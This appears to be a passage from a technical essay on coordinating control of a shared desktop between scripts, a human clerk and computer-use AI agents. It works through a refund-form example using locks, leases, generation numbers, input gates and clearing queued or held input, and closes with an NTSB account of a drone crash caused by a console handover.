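But background delivery, which protects the user's work from the agent, does not keep everyone else's input out of the refund form. The agent in the timeline used only accessibility actions, and the customer still got $488 because the form was in front when the 8 arrived. If the form had been behind another window, the 8 would have gone into that window instead. In Cua's tests, a background action passes if it changes the app's state without changing the focus, moving the real pointer or reordering the windows. Such a test can establish that the agent did not disturb the user, but it does not check whether someone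 else's keystroke reached the agent's window.

The separation is also incomplete. Keystrokes sent to a process still need a focused field inside the app. For some browser-based fields, Cua's driver has to click the field before typing, and someone working in the same window can move the focus between the click and the typing. Some software, including games and the 3D program Blender, accepts input only when it is in front. For these programs, the driver raises the window, sends the input and restores the previous app, and anything the clerk types during that interval can go into the agent's window. Cua also states that all sessions using its driver share one screen, keyboard and focus, and that the driver admits native input one action at a time. Two agents' actions therefore can't overlap, but one agent can still act between another's click and its typing.

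An agent may not be able to work in the background. The shop's office computer runs Windows, and according to *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026), Codex relies on capturing the visible screen there, so it has to take over the active desktop.

A separate virtual display or machine gives the agent its own keyboard and pointer. Bonacci writes that Cua had long recommended isolated machines because an ordinary desktop has one cursor and one keyboard for one focused window. But in a takeover, the half-completed form is already open on the clerk's desktop, so the agent would have to open a new form on the separate display and start the refund again. The stray 8 can't reach the new form, but it can still complete the amount in the old one. If the script's Enter is also on its way, the shop refunds $48 twice, once from each form.

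### What the controllers still share

Most of what the agent and the others share lies outside the keyboard and pointer. They share the clipboard, for example, because a computer normally has only one. Suppose the agent copies 48 from the list of approved refunds. Before it pastes the number, the clerk, working in an email, copies an order total of 125. The agent then pastes 125 into the correct field of the correct window. OpenAI lists the clipboard among the things that Codex can interact with in an app, and Anthropic's command-line version of Claude requests clipboard access from the user as an extra permission. That permission lets Claude use the clipboard but doesn't prevent others from changing its contents.

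A similar problem can occur with files, even when neither program touches the other's window. If the script has read the list of approved refunds into memory, it may later save its copy over the agent's and erase the agent's note that it has dealt with order 7315. Whoever reads the list next may then refund the order again.

Separate windows often also share a login. OpenAI warns that when Codex uses a person's browser, websites may treat its clicks and form submissions as coming from that person's account. The shop's server may therefore record the clerk's refunds and the agent's under the same name. If the clerk logs out in one tab, the agent's form in another tab may stop working.

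An action in one app can also affect another. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email app, which may open Chrome even if the user never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. If a person is typing in another app, the new window could take the focus halfway through a word.

Another controller can use the same window as the agent, and OpenAI's promise of non-interference doesn't cover that case. OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* tells users not to run two computer-use tasks in the same app at once, because Codex then has much more trouble keeping track of the window and its state.

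OpenAI enforces more than this in one case, when users let Codex work on a Mac after its screen has locked. OpenAI says that Codex then blocks local use, covers the displays and locks the Mac again if it detects someone using the keyboard or pointer. These measures protect against a person who walks up to the machine, but they may not stop a script that is already running on it. On an unlocked computer, preventing two controllers from using the same app at once depends largely on people following OpenAI's advice, which the clerk at the refund desk may never have read.

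## Who may send input: locks, leases and generation numbers

The script, the clerk and the agent are all able to type into the refund form, but only the session's current owner is allowed to. Ownership is the exclusive right to send input to a session, and a known authority grants and withdraws it. The authority can be a lock file, a small server or a manager with a list, provided that every controller uses the same one.

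### What doesn't count as ownership

Window focus determines where ordinary keystrokes go, but it doesn't establish who controls the session. MacStories reported that Codex can operate Mac apps without bringing them to the front, so an agent can fill in the refund form while the clerk's email has the focus. An agent can also take the focus with one click, even if no one has given it the session.

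Permission to use an application doesn't establish whose turn it is to send input either. On a Mac, OpenAI separates the system permissions that let Codex see and operate apps from the approvals that determine which apps it may use. An approval can stay in force indefinitely, regardless of whose turn it is. A program can also have the turn but lack permission. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, computer use is view-only in browsers, so a session could have exclusive use of the computer and still be unable to type into the refund form.

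Assigning ownership to whoever typed last is even worse. The clerk would become the owner by accidentally pressing Tab, and the 8 that arrived late from the script would make a dead process the owner of the form.

The manager's instruction to finish order 7315 gives the agent a task but doesn't make the agent the owner. The script keeps its right to type until someone withdraws that right.

### Who grants it and who can withdraw it

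Conference software has a similar problem when several people want the same audio channel or whiteboard. *The Binary Floor Control Protocol (BFCP)* (Camarillo, Drage and colleagues, 2021) defines a floor as temporary permission to use a shared resource. A floor chair decides who gets the floor, and a floor control server keeps the record. Participants send requests to the server, which can queue the requests and notify participants when they have the floor. One participant can also request the floor for another.

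If the chair gives the floor to someone new, the server must first revoke it from the current holder. At the refund desk, the manager would be the chair and a small program on the office computer would be the server. When the manager assigns the agent, the program withdraws the script's ownership before recording the agent as the owner. Between the two steps nobody owns the session, so nobody should type into it.

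The protocol doesn't define how to choose an owner, so the shop would have to write its own rules. Workable rules would let the manager withdraw ownership from anyone, the clerk withdraw it from any program, and a program release only its own. The rules also have to cover an owner that crashes, since it can't release its ownership.

Camarillo and colleagues point out that when one participant holds a floor, others may still be able to use the resource without having the right to. A record of ownership is useful only if the controllers consult it or another component enforces it.

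### Claude Code's lock

On the Mac, Claude Code uses a lock to let only one session at a time control the computer. A session takes the lock at its first computer-use action and keeps it until the session exits, which may be long after the task has finished. If a second session tries to use the computer, its action fails with an error that names the session holding the lock, so the user knows which one to close.

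Pressing Esc returns control to the person, but the session keeps the lock. According to an earlier version of the same page, Esc released it, so a harness built on that description could now wait indefinitely for the release. Releasing the lock on Esc lets a second Claude session start clicking while the clerk is still correcting the form, but keeping it prevents any other session from using the computer until someone closes the first one.

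Under the current rule, the lock can also name a Claude session while the clerk is typing. Another session can tell from the error that it is not allowed to act, but not who is using the computer.

Claude Code tests whether a holder has crashed by checking whether its process is still running. The test is sound because a dead process can't send anything more. It doesn't detect a session that hangs while its process stays alive, so someone has to notice the hang and exit the session by hand.

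Anthropic does not describe the lock as excluding people or unrelated programs, and there is no reason for a script that types through PyAutoGUI to acquire it.

Computer scientists call a lock of this kind advisory. It conflicts only with other attempts to take the same lock. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) explains why Google chose advisory locks for Chubby, the service its programs used to agree on which of them was in charge. The locks often protected resources that belonged to other services, and enforcing them would have required extensive changes to those services. A desktop has the same difficulty, because no single vendor controls all the programs that can type on it.

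Thrum, a tool that runs teams of coding agents in tmux, has a lock that covers even less. The lock keeps the keystrokes of Thrum's own messages from mixing when several arrive at once. A queue sends each session one command at a time, waiting for the pane to go silent before sending the next. If someone has opened the pane and paused halfway through typing a line, Thrum's command could end up on the same line.

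### Ownership with an expiry date

A lock that only its owner can release may be held forever if the owner hangs. A lease is ownership that expires unless the owner renews it.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. In its example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file. During those ten seconds, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server, and the server won't install a new version without the workstation's approval. If the workstation becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire before installing the new version.

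The owner has to treat the lease as slightly shorter than the authority does, or both could act at once. Gray and Cheriton give the usable term as:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the lease term at the server, m_prop is a message's travel time, m_proc is the processing time at each end, and ε is an allowance for differences between the clocks. If the term is ten seconds, travel takes 20 milliseconds, processing takes 5 milliseconds at each end, and the clock allowance is 100 milliseconds, the owner can rely on the lease for 9.87 seconds.

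The authority can also crash and lose its record of who holds a lease. Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy is to save the longest lease term granted and, after a restart, delay all writes for that long. An authority for the refund desk would likewise wait before naming a new owner.

A short lease lets a successor start sooner after a failure, but it can also expire while its owner is working normally. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a scheme in which language-model agents edit shared material under a write lock that lasts 30 seconds by default. If an agent doesn't finish in time, the authority reverts to the last saved version. The lock can therefore expire while the model is still generating a valid change. This problem was not foreseen, and the paper gives no formula for choosing a safe lock duration. A computer-use model can also reason for longer than 30 seconds between two clicks.

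The harness can avoid this by renewing the lease in the background while the model generates. Chubby's client library does something similar, and each renewal normally adds 12 seconds. But background renewal shows only that the harness is running. A model stuck in a loop could keep control of the refund form all day, so the authority also needs a time limit for the whole task.

When renewals stop getting through, a Chubby client can't tell whether it has lost its session. The library then blocks the application's calls for a grace period, 45 seconds by default, while it tries to reconnect. It can also warn the application to stop work until the session's status is known. Similarly, a harness should not send clicks or any other input while it can't confirm its lease.

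### An owner that pauses past its deadline

An owner can stop when its lease expires only if it is running at that moment. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a client that gets lease 33 and then pauses, perhaps for garbage collection, until after the lease has expired. A second client gets lease 34 and writes to the shared storage. The first client then resumes where it left off and sends its own write.

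These numbers are generation numbers, which rise at every change of owner. Kleppmann calls them fencing tokens.

The same failure can happen at the refund desk. Suppose the script is owner 33 with a ten-second lease, and this time it stalls before sending its 8, so the 8 is still planned input. The times in the table are illustrative, and the last two columns compare a desktop that accepts all input with one that refuses input from earlier owners.

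| Time (seconds) | What happens | Amount, all input accepted | Amount, old owners refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority renews the script's lease until second 10. The script types a 4. | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | The script checks its lease, finds nine seconds left, and pauses just before sending the 8. | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | The script's lease expires. | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | The authority makes the agent owner 34. | 4 | 4 |
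| 14 | The agent reads the form, selects the amount and types 48. | 48 | 48 |
| 16 | The script resumes and sends the 8, marked 33. | 488 | 48 |
| 17 | The agent clicks "Issue refund". | $488 refunded | $48 refunded |

The lease was valid when the script checked it. Checking later wouldn't fix this, because the pause can always happen between the last check and sending the input. Input can also arrive late even if the sender doesn't pause. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

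The script may be working exactly as its programmer intended. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about a paused worker whose job has gone to another worker. The paused worker has received no notice that it lost its authority, so only a check at the place it writes to can stop it.

### The check belongs at the gate

In Kleppmann's solution, every write carries the sender's number, and the storage service rejects a write whose number is lower than one it has already processed. Chubby used a similar method, in which a lock holder could ask for a sequencer, a string containing the lock's name, the mode in which the client holds it, and its generation number. The client sent this string with its requests, and the receiving server was supposed to reject any request whose sequencer was no longer valid. According to Burrows, adding this kind of protection to an existing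 system took only one statement to acquire the lock, one extra parameter to carry its number with each write, and one if-statement in the file server to reject a write whose number is too low.

The refund form's amount field can't check a generation number, so it accepts an 8 from anyone. The check therefore has to happen at an input gate, a component that every controlled input must pass through and that can refuse it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* allows for such a gateway in front of the target, rejecting old numbers on the target's behalf.

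The gate must receive the new number when ownership changes. Kleppmann's storage service gets it with the new owner's first write, so the old owner's input can still be accepted until then. In the table, the agent became the owner at second 12 but typed nothing until second 14. If the script had resumed at second 13, a gate that had received nothing from owner 34 would have accepted the 8. The authority should therefore send the gate the new number before it tells the agent to begin, so that the gate rejects anything marked 33 while the agent is reading the form.

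The gate also has to check the number and pass on the input in a single step. If it checks the 8, pauses, and passes the input on after ownership has changed, it has the same fault as the script.

The harness should mark each action with the generation number that was current when the model planned it. Suppose the agent is owner 34 and has planned a click on "Issue refund" when the clerk takes over as owner 35. The clerk corrects the form and hands the session back, making the agent owner 36. The gate refuses the old click because it is still marked 34, even though the same agent owns the session again. If the harness added the number only at dispatch, the click would be marked 36 and the gate would accept it.

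The authority must also keep the current number on disk. If the count restarts at 1 after a crash, the gate may refuse the rightful owner, or a leftover action from an earlier owner may carry a number that looks current.

*LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that run laboratory instruments, combines several of these mechanisms. While an agent holds an exclusive lease, only that agent may submit tasks that change the instrument's state. Other agents that request the instrument get an error with the current holder and the time the lease expires. The protocol raises the generation number each time it grants a lease, and it rejects tasks submitted under a lease that has expired and been granted to another agent.

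An action can pass this check and still be wrong. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a current number only makes a change eligible for the normal checks, which it can still fail. Owner 34 can type 84 by mistake, and a gate that checks only numbers will let it through.

### What the gate cannot refuse

A gate controls only the input that passes through it. The clerk's physical keyboard normally reaches Windows through its own driver, so its keystrokes bypass an ordinary gate for scripts and agents. The system may be able to pause the keyboard, but someone then has to decide whether a program should be able to block the person at the keyboard.

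The script can also bypass the gate, whatever its generation number, if it can call SendInput itself or use an old handle to the refund form. The shop would have to remove those routes. On a Mac, for instance, it could grant the Accessibility permission only to the gate and have the scripts and agents send their input through it.

The gate also can't stop input that has already passed it. In the original refund example, the script's 8 is waiting in the remote-desktop software. A gate on the script's computer accepted the 8 while the script was still the owner and can no longer stop it, but a gate on the office computer, at the other end of the connection, can still refuse it on arrival. The closer the gate is to the application, the less input can be waiting beyond it. However, ordinary remote-desktop software doesn't mark keystrokes with generation numbers, so the gate would need a separate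 connection for each owner and would refuse everything from the previous owner's connection.

For the same reason, a new generation number isn't evidence of what happened under the old one. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), where agents hand parts of a budget to other agents, generation numbers determine which later messages the system accepts. To take back money that an earlier agent might have spent, the system also needs evidence of how that agent's action ended. If owner 33 clicked "Issue refund" before losing the session, making the agent owner 34 doesn't show whether the customer got the money.

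The designer of Redlock, a locking method Kleppmann had criticized, objected to Kleppmann's solution, and the objection applies with some force to desktops. Writing as antirez (2016), he argued that people often need locks precisely because they have no other control over the shared resource. The resource might be a physical object or another company's programming interface, and neither can check a number. He also asked why anyone who could reject conflicting writes would still need a strong lock.

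He is right that many resources, such as a text field in a browser, can't check numbers. A gate gets around this only where the shop can force input through it. But a takeover uses the lock to determine who should finish order 7315 and the number to block input left over from whoever had the job before.

antirez also suggested giving each lock a random token that the owner stores in the resource, then allowing a change only if the same token is still there. The shop's server could do this by storing the agent's token with order 7315 and issuing the refund only if the request carries that token. This would stop an old request even if it had passed the gate long before, but it requires changes to the shop's server, and an agent working through the screen usually can't make them.

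Chubby had a simpler fallback for servers that couldn't check sequencers. If a lock's holder failed or became unreachable, Chubby let no one else take the lock for a set time of up to one minute, so that delayed requests could arrive before a new owner started. Burrows called this imperfect, and one minute would have been too short for the 90-second delay at GitHub.

### A person at the keyboard

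The clerk doesn't fit easily into a scheme designed for programs, because people don't renew leases and their keystrokes carry no generation number. The clerk may also be the only one who notices that the agent is about to refund $488.

Under strict turn-taking, the clerk would ask for the session and wait. This can feel natural in a terminal. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) observes that a command prompt clearly marks the boundary between turns, since the user has the initiative until submitting a request and gets it back when the agent finishes. A graphical desktop has no such boundary, so the paper recommends explicit rules for turns there, along with an easy way for people to step in during a task. A clerk who can only wait in a queue may be unable to stop the wrong refund.

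The alternative is to let a person interrupt at any time. LAP makes such an exception for emergencies. Its emergency stop halts the instrument without a lease and regardless of the sender's credentials, but doesn't give the sender the right to run new tasks.

Codex's locked use, in which someone starts a task from another device after the Mac's screen has locked, also separates stopping the agent from gaining control. Anyone at the Mac can stop Codex by using the keyboard or pointer, which makes Codex lock the Mac again. That person must then unlock the Mac to use it, and Codex will not unlock it automatically until someone has unlocked it by hand.

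This makes accidental interruption easy. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes an overlay on the locked screen that prompts people to press any key or click to unlock. A cleaner wiping the keyboard could end an overnight task, and the person who started it from a phone would have to come back to the desk. That is acceptable on an unattended Mac, where unexpected input may come from an intruder, but it would be much harder to accept on a computer that a clerk uses all day.

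Users stop Claude Code by pressing Esc, a deliberate signal that is less likely to stop a task by accident. Claude Code also intercepts the keystroke, so it doesn't close a dialog box. But Anthropic doesn't list ordinary typing as a way to stop Claude, so a clerk who misses the notification about Esc and starts correcting the amount may be typing at the same time as Claude.

Anthropic says that when Claude works in the background, it "generally waits" while someone is typing. This doesn't establish ownership, because a person who stops typing may still be using the session, as when a clerk filling in a form pauses to look up an order number.

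| Rule | How the clerk gets control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict turns | Asks and waits for the agent to finish | The clerk can't stop a mistake in time |
| One stop key | Presses that key | Other typing can mix with the agent's |
| Any local input stops the agent | Touches the keyboard or mouse | Accidents stop the task, perhaps halfway through |
| The agent waits for a pause in typing | Keeps typing | A pause to think looks like the end of the work |

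For refunds, an accidental stop usually wastes a few minutes, whereas failing to stop can cost hundreds of dollars. The agent should therefore stop as soon as the clerk touches the form, and resume only after someone deliberately hands it back. When the gate detects the clerk's input, it would refuse the rest of the agent's batch, and the authority would make the clerk owner 35. The gate has to distinguish the clerk's keystrokes from the agent's, or the agent's own first character would stop it. The gate could also discard the clerk's first keystroke, as Claude Code does with Esc, so that a stray Tab stops the agent without moving the focus.

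The rule needs a narrower scope to let the clerk keep working in other windows, because otherwise every email the clerk wrote would stop the refund. The gate could react only to input in the refund window while the agent works in the background. In Zhou and colleagues' design, the harness states when a control method needs foreground input, and the agent would then have to request the whole keyboard. If it also needs the clipboard, it should get both or neither. BFCP already handles a request for several floors this way, so a participant never holds one floor while waiting for another.

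Once the clerk owns the session, a timer shouldn't return it to the agent. A script that is silent for ten seconds may have hung, but a clerk can easily spend that long on the phone with the customer whose refund is on the screen. If the clerk goes home without handing the session back, the manager can withdraw ownership and assign the agent again.

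## Stopping the previous controller and clearing what it left

Suppose the manager has made the agent owner 34, and the gate refuses anything marked 33. The session can still change without the agent's input. The script's 8 may still be in the browser's queue, the script's process may still be running, and a Ctrl key it pressed may still be down.

The agent should wait for quiescence, the condition in which no earlier controller's planned, queued, in-flight or held input can still change the session. Held input is a key, modifier or mouse button that has been pressed but not released. A session that has stopped changing may not be quiescent, because the next keystroke may not have arrived yet. Quiescence covers only input from earlier controllers, so the agent has to check separately for other changes, such as the refund page refreshing itself or logging the clerk out.

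### Requests, acknowledgements and silence

A controller may keep acting after someone asks it to stop. In Agno's agent framework, the cancel function marks a run for cancellation, and the run stops after its current step finishes. If that step is clicking "Issue refund", the money goes out after the manager has asked the agent to stop.

An acknowledgement is better evidence, but its meaning depends on the software that sends it. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a framework in which a program can interrupt an agent with an urgent message and wait for an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement confirms that the framework will cancel the agent's current turn, but it doesn't show whether a digit the agent typed earlier has reached the form.

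An agent may also have sub-agents that do parts of its work. In a sample program for its Agents API, OpenAI uses separate events for an idle session, a cancelled turn and a completed turn. The program keeps listening when the session goes idle and finishes normally only when the main agent's turn is complete. That is sensible for getting an answer, but a program that manages a takeover would also have to account for the sub-agents, since any of them might be typing.

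A period without input is the weakest evidence that no more input will come from the previous controller. In the earlier remote-desktop example, the office computer received nothing from the script for 40 seconds, and then the 8 arrived.

### Has the clerk finished typing?

People don't send an event when they finish, so developers are often tempted to rely on silence. A pause is poor evidence that someone has finished with a form, though waiting while they type, as Anthropic's Claude generally does on a Mac, is a reasonable way to avoid interrupting a word.

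Suppose the clerk stops typing for more than ten seconds eleven times in an hour, ten times to read an order or listen to a customer and once because the work is done. An agent that treats ten seconds of silence as a handover is wrong ten times out of eleven. If two of the ten working pauses last over a minute, an agent that waits a full minute is still wrong two times out of three. These numbers are invented, but anyone who answers the phone while filling in forms will pause in a similar pattern.

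A pause can mean the opposite of what the agent assumes. For example, a clerk who notices a wrong amount may stop typing to look at it.

The agent still needs the clerk to hand over control deliberately, but after that it can use typing pauses to choose when to act. If the clerk has handed over the refund form and is now writing an email, the agent can wait for a pause before doing anything that would take focus away from the email.

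### What has to happen, and how to tell

Reaching quiescence takes five steps. The first is to refuse new input, because otherwise the old controller can refill a queue the agent has just emptied.

| Step | Good evidence that it is done | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new input | The gate confirms that it now rejects the old controller's input | The old controller's reply that it will stop |
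| Cancel planned input | The harness lists the actions it dropped, and the old processes, including background ones, have exited | A "cancelled" status on the model's turn |
| Drain or discard queued input | A later event sent by the same route has taken effect, or the gate has a record of what it removed | A screen that has stopped changing |
| Release held input | The system reports every key and button as up | A success reply from the release command |
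| Wait for in-flight effects | The application or server confirms the result of each action, or the harness lists the action as unknown | The loading spinner has gone |

### How Linux can pause an emulated keyboard

On Linux desktops that use Wayland, a program called the compositor receives input and passes it to applications, which makes it a natural input gate. Scripts and agents can use the library libei to send emulated input to the compositor. The *EI Protocol documentation* explains that the sender, or client, connects through a socket and acts roughly like a physical device plugged into the computer.

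According to the protocol's *ei_device* page, every new device starts paused, and the client may not send input through it until the compositor resumes it. The client then sends a start_emulating request to announce that it is about to begin sending input. This request opens an emulation sequence and carries a number that must increase each time the client makes the request.

The client groups its input into frames. The compositor should not process a key press until it receives the end of the frame, and a press and release within one frame cancel each other out. Typing one digit therefore takes at least two frames.

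If the refund desk ran on such a system, the takeover could go like this:

| What happens | Amount field |
|---|---|
| The compositor gives the script an emulated keyboard, which starts paused. | Empty |
| The compositor resumes the keyboard, and the script opens sequence 1. | Empty |
| The script types a 4, and the compositor passes it to the browser. | 4 |
| The manager gives the job to the agent, and the compositor pauses the script's keyboard. | 4 |
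| The script has not yet read the notice of the pause and sends an 8. The compositor refuses it. | 4 |
| The compositor resumes the agent's keyboard, and the agent opens a sequence of its own. | 4 |

After the compositor pauses the script's input device, it accepts no further events from that device until it resumes it, even if the script has hung. If the script sends an 8 during the pause, the compositor may discard it without returning an error, and the script's log may then record a digit that was never received.

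The protocol helps the compositor recognize such late input. Each pause notice has a serial number, and each frame from the client carries the last serial number from the compositor that the client had processed. If the frame with the 8 carries a lower number than the pause notice, the script sent it before processing the notice.

Pausing a device also returns it to a neutral state, releasing any keys, modifiers or buttons that were down and ending any touches. But when the client ends its own sequence with a stop_emulating request, the protocol only recommends that the compositor reset the device, and it advises the client to send the releases itself beforehand. For a takeover, the compositor should therefore pause the device even if the old controller has already sent stop_emulating.

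The sequence number helps if the compositor later resumes the same device. If the clerk interrupts the agent and then hands the form back, the agent has to open a new sequence with a higher number, which separates its new input from what it sent before the interruption. But the client chooses this number, so it is not a generation number in the sense used for ownership. A badly written client can still put an old planned click into the new sequence. A remote-desktop client may also keep one sequence open for the whole connection, however many times control passes between the clerk and the agent.

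The main limit, as with any gate, is that a pause affects the device but not the events that the compositor has already passed on. Applications receive emulated input as if it came from a real keyboard, so an 8 that got through just before the pause is in the browser's queue like any other keystroke.

The pause doesn't affect the clerk's physical keyboard or the accessibility interface either. But the compositor can tell emulated events from physical ones, so it could pause the agent at the clerk's first keystroke.

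### Aborting at once or finishing the step

The script may still have pending tasks after the gate blocks its input. Someone has to cancel those tasks too, because the gate may later accept the script's input again, and the script may have other ways to issue a refund.

A paused agent can resume its old task. In the service described in H Company's *Watch and steer sessions*, pausing an agent keeps its state so that it can continue later, and sending it a message resumes it automatically. Suppose the manager pauses such an agent halfway through order 7315, assigns a second agent, and then messages the first to ask how far it got. The message restarts the first agent, and both agents are now working on the same refund. Cancelling instead ends the session permanently, but the manager can still read the full record of what the agent saw and did.

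The developer also has to decide when a cancelled agent stops. Feng and colleagues left open whether it should abort immediately or finish the current step. Agno finishes the step so that the work doesn't stop in an inconsistent state. If the script aborts between typing the 4 and the 8, for example, it leaves a valid but wrong amount.

But finishing a step is safe only if everything left in it is safe. If the clerk interrupts because the amount reads 488, and the "step" is a batch that ends with a click on "Issue refund", finishing it sends the money the clerk was trying to keep. A harness should therefore treat each action as a separate step. After an interruption, it can release a key that is already pressed and can usually finish typing a number into an unsubmitted form, but it should never start an action that submits, sends or deletes.

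Some actions can't be stopped partway. For example, when a harness selects the amount, types 48 and presses Enter in a single SendInput call, it can stop only before the call.

Letting the old owner finish a step also conflicts with refusing new input at once, because the rest of the step has to pass the gate. A simple compromise is for the gate to accept only key and button releases from the old owner. This prevents a stuck Ctrl key, which is harder for the agent to notice than a half-typed number. The number stays incomplete, but the agent will check the amount anyway.

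CloudWeGo's framework can wait for a safe point and, if none comes before a timeout (five seconds in its example), cancel immediately and terminate nested sub-agents. The timeout handles steps that never end, but the agent could issue a refund in less than five seconds, so the gate should be closed during the wait. After an immediate cancellation, the harness has to assume that the agent could have stopped anywhere, including between pressing a key and releasing it.

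Feng and colleagues want policymakers to work with evaluators on tests of whether such controls behave as expected. A good test would interrupt the agent once during a key press and once just before a click that submits a form. A system that always finishes its current step before stopping could pass the first part and fail the second.

### Draining or discarding the queue

Draining a queue and discarding it are each wrong in some cases. Draining lets the application process the queued input before the agent acts, while discarding removes the input unread.

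If a script is stopped while entering "damaged" as the reason, the field may show "dam" while the other four letters are still in the queue. Discarding those letters leaves a fragment that somebody has to interpret. This is worse with numbers, because a fragment can look complete, as when 48 is cut to 4. Draining the queue would finish the word, but if a dialog box has opened in the meantime, the letters may go there and act as shortcuts for its buttons.

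A half-finished drag is harder to clear. Suppose the shop also tracks refunds as cards on a board, and the script is dragging order 7315 from "Approved" to "On hold", across the column marked "Refunded". If the rest of the drag is in the queue, draining the queue moves the card to "On hold". Discarding those events leaves the mouse button down, so the card follows the agent's first pointer movement. If the script stopped before sending the rest, draining can't finish the drag. The card is left over "Refunded", and releasing the button drops it there. Before releasing the button, the agent has to cancel the drag in the application, which pressing Esc often does.

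A queued confirmation key is the most dangerous case. Suppose the script presses Enter to close a notice about a saved address, but before the browser reads the key, a box to confirm a $488 refund appears with "OK" selected. Draining the queue would approve the refund, so discarding the key is clearly better. But if the queued key is Esc, which the clerk pressed to close the refund box without paying, discarding it loses the clerk's refusal and leaves the box open.

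These cases depend on what the input would do now, so someone has to inspect it. Unisys' *Input Queue Manipulation* describes a terminal system, CANDE, in which a user can put queued input into a waiting state and remove or edit entries before the system acts on them. New lines go to the end of the queue, and nothing runs until the user gives a command such as "?GO" or "?PURGE".

Ordinary desktops don't offer this for an application's queue, which other programs can't read. A gate can do something similar with input it has not yet passed on. The shop would hold or discard input still at the gate and let the application process the rest. Until the queue is empty, the agent should leave the focus where the old controller left it. Otherwise, a digit meant for the spreadsheet may end up in the refund form.

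If the queue keeps its order, the harness can send a harmless marker by the same route as the old input and wait for it to take effect, rather than use a fixed wait and guess how long draining takes. The marker could be a press of Shift that a small script in the page listens for. Once that script detects the press, the browser has taken everything ahead of it out of the queue. This check covers only that queue, so if the old script typed through a remote-desktop connection, someone has to close the connection first.

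WebDriver, a standard for controlling browsers from a program, has a similar wait built in. The 2018 W3C version divides input into ticks, and each new tick begins only after the browser has had a chance to process the page events from the last one. So when a command to perform actions succeeds, the page has had a chance to handle the keys and clicks, whereas SendInput only returns a count of the events it accepted. Even then, the refund request may still be on its way to the server.

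Ticks from different commands can still overlap if the browser runs the commands in parallel. *Add support for "Action queues" to sequencially perform actions without races*, a Firefox bug report by the developer whimboo, describes a test that failed because two clicks submitted in parallel interfered with each other after Firefox began dispatching events earlier. A newer version of the WebDriver standard gives each command a token in an actions queue, so only one set of actions runs at a time. Firefox added this queue in version 133.

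WebDriver's actions queue keeps two sets of actions from mixing, but it doesn't determine whose actions should run. If the script and the agent share a session, a click from the script can wait behind the agent's command and run as soon as that command ends. The harness still has to stop the script from submitting commands and account for those already queued.

### Releasing held keys and buttons

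WebDriver records which keys and buttons are held down. In W3C's 2018 specification, each key or button press adds the matching release to an "input cancel list", and the Release Actions command performs those releases in reverse order. If a script pressed Ctrl and then A, the command releases A first. The page receives the same kinds of events as if the script had released the keys itself, and the browser then clears its record. Releasing a key that is already up does nothing.

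Each WebDriver session has its own list. If the agent opens a new session, that session's list is empty, and Release Actions won't release a key that the script pressed in the old one. The harness has to release the script's keys through the script's session before anyone closes it. Neither list includes a Ctrl key that the clerk is holding down or that a script pressed through PyAutoGUI.

The record can also be wrong if it lists what a script attempted rather than what is actually pressed. In a bug reported by Mozilla, a simulated pen press failed because Firefox did not support pen input. Firefox had already added the matching release to its list, and performing the listed releases caused a second error. A spurious release is still less dangerous than a missing one.

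A successful reply doesn't confirm the cleanup either. MDN's *input.releaseActions command* documents the current version of the command for two-way WebDriver connections. It works on one context at a time, such as a tab, and returns an empty result, so the reply doesn't show which keys were released. In the 2018 standard, the steps for Release Actions also omit the wait for page events that follows ordinary actions, so the reply can arrive before the page has handled the releases.

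It is safer to check which keys the system reports as down, and to check more than once. Microsoft gives an example of a simulated key press that did not register immediately. A release can be delayed in the same way, so a check made too soon may still find Ctrl down.

Releasing a mouse button is also input and can do harm. Suppose the script presses the button over "Issue refund" and stops before releasing it. Browsers normally treat a press and a release on the same control as a click, so the release issues the refund. Release Actions would do this because its list contains ordinary releases, not WebDriver's separate action for cancelling a pointer's activity. Pausing a libei device could have the same effect, since it releases any button that is down.

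The harness therefore has to find out what is under the pointer before it releases a mouse button. If it is an ordinary on-screen button, the harness can usually cancel the click by moving the pointer away first, but doing that with the card on the board would drag the card somewhere else.

### The new controller's own levers

A takeover can also go wrong because of the position of the new controller's own keys or levers. On April 25, 2006, a Predator B, an unmanned surveillance aircraft used by US Customs and Border Protection, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched control from one console to another. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the agency, explains how changing consoles stopped the engine.

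The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from the first, and a second operator controlled the camera from the other. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
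| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris setting |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

The camera operator normally left the lever on the second console in the middle position. When the first console locked up, the pilot transferred control to the second without using the checklist, which required him to match the levers first. The second console's lever, still in the middle, now controlled the fuel. The engine stopped even though nobody had moved anything at that console, because the transfer alone turned the lever's position into a command.

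The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, because the second console's main display was not showing engine data. The NTSB concluded that the second console was working and that he should have been able to restart the engine if he could have diagnosed the failure quickly. The aircraft came down within 100 yards of a house, but no one on the ground was hurt.

The probable cause, according to the NTSB, included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the control station. The NTSB asked for changes that would prevent accidental engine shutdowns, rather than relying on checklists alone. It also knew of a proposal to block the transfer whenever the lever positions did not match. In 2004, the engine of a similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard had shut down after the crew switched control positions,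 but they restarted it.

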